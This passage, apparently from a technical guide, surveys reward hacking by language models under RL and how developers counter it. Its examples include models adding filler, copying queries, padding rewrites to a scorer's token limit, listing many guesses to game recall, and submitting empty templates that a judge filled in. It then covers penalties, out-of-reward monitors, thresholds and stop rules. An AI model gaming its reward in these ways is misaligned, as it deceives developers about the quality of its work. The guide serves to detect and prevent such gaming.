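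Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe the case closest to an on-topic reward in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. They rewarded a model for solving school mathematics problems and added a bonus when its sampled responses differed from one another. The model solved the problem and then added random material, which earned the bonus. One response correctly calculated that Gretchen had 110 coins, then moved on to an unrelated question about sums of powers of five.

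The researchers tried to prevent this by multiplying the bonus by the cosine between the prompt and the response. The model still added filler, but it now resembled the prompt. After correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks came to five hours a week, the model invented a second problem about how long Bobby walks his dog. Embedding models favour text that repeats names from the question, which may be why this filler still received the bonus.

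Such a gate can still reward filler. In an invented example, a plain solution has a cosine of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.1, for a bonus of 0.09. Adding filler about Bobby's dog lowers the cosine to 0.7 but raises the diversity to 0.5, for a bonus of 0.35. The gate reduces the benefit of adding filler but doesn't eliminate it, and the reduction is smallest for related filler. Chen and colleagues show one example of this behaviour, in a system designed to prevent it, and don't say how often it occurred.

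A model can also score well by copying the question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, trained models to rewrite search queries, using the nDCG of the search results as the reward. When they reproduced earlier methods, the models tended to return the original query unchanged, which was the safe choice. On the HotpotQA question set, the original queries scored 0.663, while rewrites by an untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.637.

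This is a milder failure than the others, because a copied query still finds good results and its score is justified. The model just stops searching for a better query. If a model copied a question as its answer, the answer would be worthless, but embedding similarity would give it the highest possible score.

A relevance model in commercial use could also be gamed. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at TikTok that rewrites a search using the last video the person watched. The reward is high when the search engine's relevance model scores the rewrite as relevant to videos that people clicked on and irrelevant to videos they ignored. During a pilot, the rewriter began adding phrases that covered several things the person might have meant. Someone who watched a cooking video and typed "leftover rice" might get a rewrite that mentioned recipes, storage, reheating and safety.

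This kind of hedging worked because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores for matching words, and the clicked videos covered more subjects than the ignored ones. Extra keywords therefore raised the top of the fraction more than the bottom. The relevance model also processed only the first 30 tokens of each rewrite, so going past that limit did not lower the score. Rewrites grew longer each week and more of them reached the limit, while the reward kept improving.

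In these cases, gaming takes different forms under different rewards, and fixing one form often leads to another. We can't tell from them how often gaming happens, since researchers can report only what they notice.

### Penalties for length and copying

The simplest response to padding is to charge for it. Wen and colleagues multiplied their reward by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\, 1\right)^{0.05} \times 0.98^{c}$$

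where *L* is the length in tokens and *c* is 1 if the rewrite hit the limit and 0 otherwise. A rewrite that hits the limit at 30 tokens keeps 97% of its reward. The penalty can be this small because training compares rewrites of the same search, where slight differences can change which ones come out on top.

To test the penalty, they trained two versions of the rewriter on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week:

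| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Share of rewrites cut off at the limit | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The full reward includes the penalty, so fewer penalties alone would raise it by about 1.3%, which is almost exactly the increase in the table. The 5% gain in relevance to clicked videos is better evidence that the shorter rewrites lost nothing. More than a third of rewrites still hit the limit.

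*AffectGPT-RL* considers three length penalties, which differ in how much they reduce the reward for a long list. When the reference has two emotion words and the model lists eight, the penalties multiply the reward by 0.14, 0.25 or 0.33. The third divides the logarithm of the reference's length by the logarithm of the list's length. If the reference has only one word, the logarithm of its length is 0, so any longer list earns no reward.

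A penalty that starts too late leaves room for another exploit. Wu and colleagues subtracted

$$0.2 \times \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2 \frac{|y|}{8\,|y^*|},\, 0\right),\, 4\right)$$

from their recall reward, where |*y*| is the length of the answer and |*y*\*| is the length of the reference. An answer can be eight times as long as the reference before it loses anything. The model's answers became much shorter, but it began listing possible answers instead. With "three days" as the reference, "one, two, three, four, five, six or seven days" contains both words and is well within the free allowance.

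Penalties for copying have a similar weakness. In the *SAGE* experiments, Wang and colleagues first changed the prompt, which had told the model to keep the query if it couldn't improve it. They then subtracted a small amount from the reward whenever the model copied the query exactly.

| Setting | nDCG | Share of queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 51% |
| Prompt that encourages new rewrites | 0.694 | 95% |
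| The same prompt with a penalty for copying | 0.692 | nearly 100% |

The new prompt produced almost all of the effect. The penalty slightly lowered the score, probably because some of the original queries were already the best available. A model could avoid the penalty by changing a single word, so the last column doesn't show how many of the changes were meaningful.

Sometimes a developer can change how the reward is counted so that no penalty is needed. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an agent partial credit for steps that match those of a successful attempt. An agent could otherwise earn more credit by repeating a matching step, so the method credits each step of the successful attempt only once, and only in order. An on-topic reward could use the same rule, so that an answer would earn nothing for stating the storage time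 for rice a second time.

### Measurements outside the reward

Wen and colleagues discovered the gaming in their pilot because they were tracking length and the cut-off rate, neither of which was then part of the reward. They now retrain the rewriter every week and deploy the new version only if three reward measures improve and four other measures stay within set limits. Those four are length, the cut-off rate, how evenly the rewriter spreads probability over its ten most likely next tokens, and how low a probability it assigns to its own text.

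Over five months, this procedure accepted 16 of 20 new versions. It rejected one because its reward had fallen and three because a measure outside the reward had moved out of range. Some of those three may have been false alarms, since the reward was flat in each case and the problem disappeared the next week, though Wen and colleagues present them as failures that the reward alone would have missed. The pilot is stronger evidence for independent monitors than these three rejections are.

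A measure is most useful as a monitor when it is not part of the reward. Once Wen and colleagues began to penalize length, training pushed the rewriter to keep its output short even if it gamed the relevance model in another way, so normal length became weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. Wu and colleagues reported their main results in recall, which their model had gamed in an earlier test. This is reasonable because they trained the final models on a judge's verdicts, so inflating recall earned no reward.

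Answer length needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a check only for long answers would miss a model whose answers become too short. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose reward depended only on whether its final label was correct. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no real content.

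A change in the scorer can look like a change in the model. When TikTok upgraded its relevance model, the new rewriter's lead over the deployed one jumped to about 0.07 for a week and then returned to its usual level. Scoring both rewriters with the same version of the scorer, as Wen and colleagues did, limits this confusion but doesn't remove it, because the new rewriter had been trained against the old scorer.

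User behavior is the most convincing check. TikTok's users had to reword their searches less often after the rewriter was introduced, and the reward didn't include that measure. Wen and colleagues also limited the harm a bad rewrite could do by adding its score to the original ranking signals. When they let the new score replace the original signal in the last ranking stage, some engagement figures rose, but more unsafe content got through and some searches failed badly.

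### Thresholds in place of maximization

If every score above a threshold earns the same reward, the model gains nothing by raising its score further once it passes the threshold. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) uses this idea for another emotion recognition model. A cosine of at least 0.7 earns a reward of 1, a cosine from 0.5 up to 0.7 earns 0.5, and anything lower earns 0. With the invented scores for the rice answers, the echo would no longer earn more than the plain answer.

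The Tibetan reward that Zhang and colleagues used also has a threshold, but the reward keeps increasing with similarity above that threshold. This gives a weak model a clearer direction for improvement, but it also leaves the incentive to push the score as high as possible.

Suppose the developer in the earlier calculation uses a flat reward, accepting every answer with an above-average score and picking one of them at random. About half of the ordinary answers pass, and so do all of the worthless 2%. Worthless answers therefore make up 0.02/(0.02 + 0.49), or about 4%, of those that pass.

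| Method | Worthless winner, 16 samples | Worthless winner, 256 samples | Average quality, 16 samples | Average quality, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 28% | 99% | 0.35 | −1.98 |
| Pick at random above the threshold | 4% | 4% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without the fault, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers would give a quality of 1.25, so the threshold protects against the fault but loses much of the possible gain. Using a second, different score to choose among the accepted answers could recover some of that gain.

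There is little experimental evidence on thresholds, and not all of it favours them. Wang and colleagues compared binary and continuous versions of a predicted reward for critiques. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.547 on seven benchmarks with the binary version and 0.555 with the continuous one. A yes-or-no reward discards information, which can matter more than gaming when the score is good. A model can also use a trick to reach the threshold. Wang and colleagues' similarity reward for critiques added a fixed bonus above a cutoff of 0.5, so if the run that ended in repeated critiques used the same rule, the cutoff didn't prevent the repetition.

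### A second judge of another kind

A second scorer helps to the extent that it rejects worthless answers the first one accepts. Suppose it rejects nine in ten of them. The share of worthless answers that get through falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that one of them scores highest among 16 samples falls from 28% to 3%. With 256 samples, that chance is still 40%. If the second scorer accepts all the worthless answers that the first accepts, the chance doesn't fall at all.

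An embedding model and a language-model judge are a sensible pair because they work differently. Chen and colleagues stopped the filler about Bobby's dog by replacing the check on the final answer with a reward model that scored the whole response. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B decide whether each answer agreed with the reference. The model trained on its verdicts scored 34.7 and 19.5 points higher than the models trained on the two recall rewards. But the same judge apparently measured the improvement, so these figures may overstate it.

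Another kind of second score measures how unusual an answer is. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model placed a long, wrong solution to a mathematics problem in the top 0.2% of the answers it scored. A separate "caution" score marked the solution as unlike normal good answers. The solution had also ignored the required format, which may have triggered the warning. A wrong answer in the right format would be a harder test. A caution score could also penalize good but unusual answers, such as one that corrects a mistaken question.

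Judges are slow, however. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) compared two ways of deciding whether an agent's action matched a planned step. Measured against human labels, an embedding check with a threshold was 81.3% accurate and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o was 85.4% accurate and took about 780 seconds. Nobody had optimized the action-step pairs against either method, so the small gap in accuracy doesn't show that the two would be equally safe as rewards.

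A developer can limit the cost by sending the judge only the answers with the highest similarity scores, since those have the most influence on training. Checking only the top answer in each group of 16 cuts the number of calls by 94%. If the judge rejects that answer, the developer can send the one with the next-highest score.

Another option is to improve the main reward model. CARP, for example, makes a reward model less sensitive to length before another model is trained against it.

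### Fresh checks during a run

A judge can have faults that a model learns to exploit, and people may have to find them. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to propose research ideas. A language-model judge scored each proposal by comparing it with the abstract of a real paper. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. The model had stopped writing ideas and was submitting an empty template with a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge, which had the real abstract in its prompt, filled in the missing idea and gave the proposal full marks.

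The researchers found this by reading responses that had received the maximum reward, which was more likely to reveal the problem than reading a random sample. If 2% of answers are worthless but always outscore the rest, ten random answers would include at least one of them only 18% of the time. Ten winners of best-of-16 selections would include at least one 96% of the time.

People should read new answers at regular intervals, because labels collected before training describe answers that the model may no longer write. Wang and colleagues trained a second model, the same size as the one that writes the critiques, to predict the critique reward. Its accuracy fell during training when they left it unchanged, but it stayed accurate when they kept updating it on the latest critiques. With updating, average benchmark accuracy was modestly higher, at 0.555 instead of 0.549 with one base model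 and 0.636 instead of 0.627 with another. Updating too aggressively lowered accuracy with the first base model to 0.541.

Language models can help keep the criteria up to date. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write long research answers. At each step, GPT-4.1 compared several answers to the same question and wrote new grading criteria, including some that penalized any gaming it found. For instance, if answers copied retrieved text word for word to improve their citation scores, a new criterion could penalize copying.

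The system drops any criterion on which all the sampled answers get the same score, since it can't help rank them. If every answer to a question copies its sources, for example, a rule against copying penalizes them all equally and is dropped, though GRPO couldn't have learned from identical penalties anyway. Rules against this kind of behavior work best while some of the answers still avoid it.

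The developer should also collect fresh human labels once a relevance scorer passes the ceiling set by human disagreement.

### When to stop a run

The developer should set limits for each monitor before training starts, because it is tempting to explain away a warning while the reward is rising. The invented run below trains a model on embedding similarity plus a preference score. Every 200 steps, the developer measures the following on 200 new questions:

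| Step | Similarity reward | Mean words | Answers that restate the question | Accepted by a language-model judge | People say it answered their question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 120 | 4% | 71% | 68% |
| 200 | 0.70 | 118 | 5% | 78% | 75% |
| 400 | 0.76 | 124 | 6% | 82% | 79% |
| 600 | 0.81 | 139 | 11% | 82% | 78% |
| 800 | 0.86 | 171 | 24% | 77% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 214 | 43% | 66% | 58% |

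The limits are 90 to 150 words and at most 10% of answers restating the question. The developer also agrees to pause if the judge's acceptance rate falls more than three points below its best level. None of these measures is part of the reward.

The run should pause at step 600, when restatements pass 10%. Nothing else has clearly gone wrong. The judge's figure is unchanged, and the drop from 79% to 78% in people's reports is smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is about three percentage points. But the reward has risen by 0.05 since step 400 without any sign that answers have improved. The developer should read the ten answers with the highest similarity scores. If several open by repeating the question, the model has learned the exploit.

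The last two rows show what would happen if the run continued. By step 800, length and the judge's acceptance rate have also crossed their limits. By step 1,000, people are less satisfied than before training, even though the reward has kept rising throughout.

The developer should go back to the model saved at step 400. The model at step 600 already restates the question more often, and training it further with the same reward would soon make the restating more common. Before resuming, the developer should change the reward, for example by capping the credit for similarity, and choose a new set of questions for the checks.
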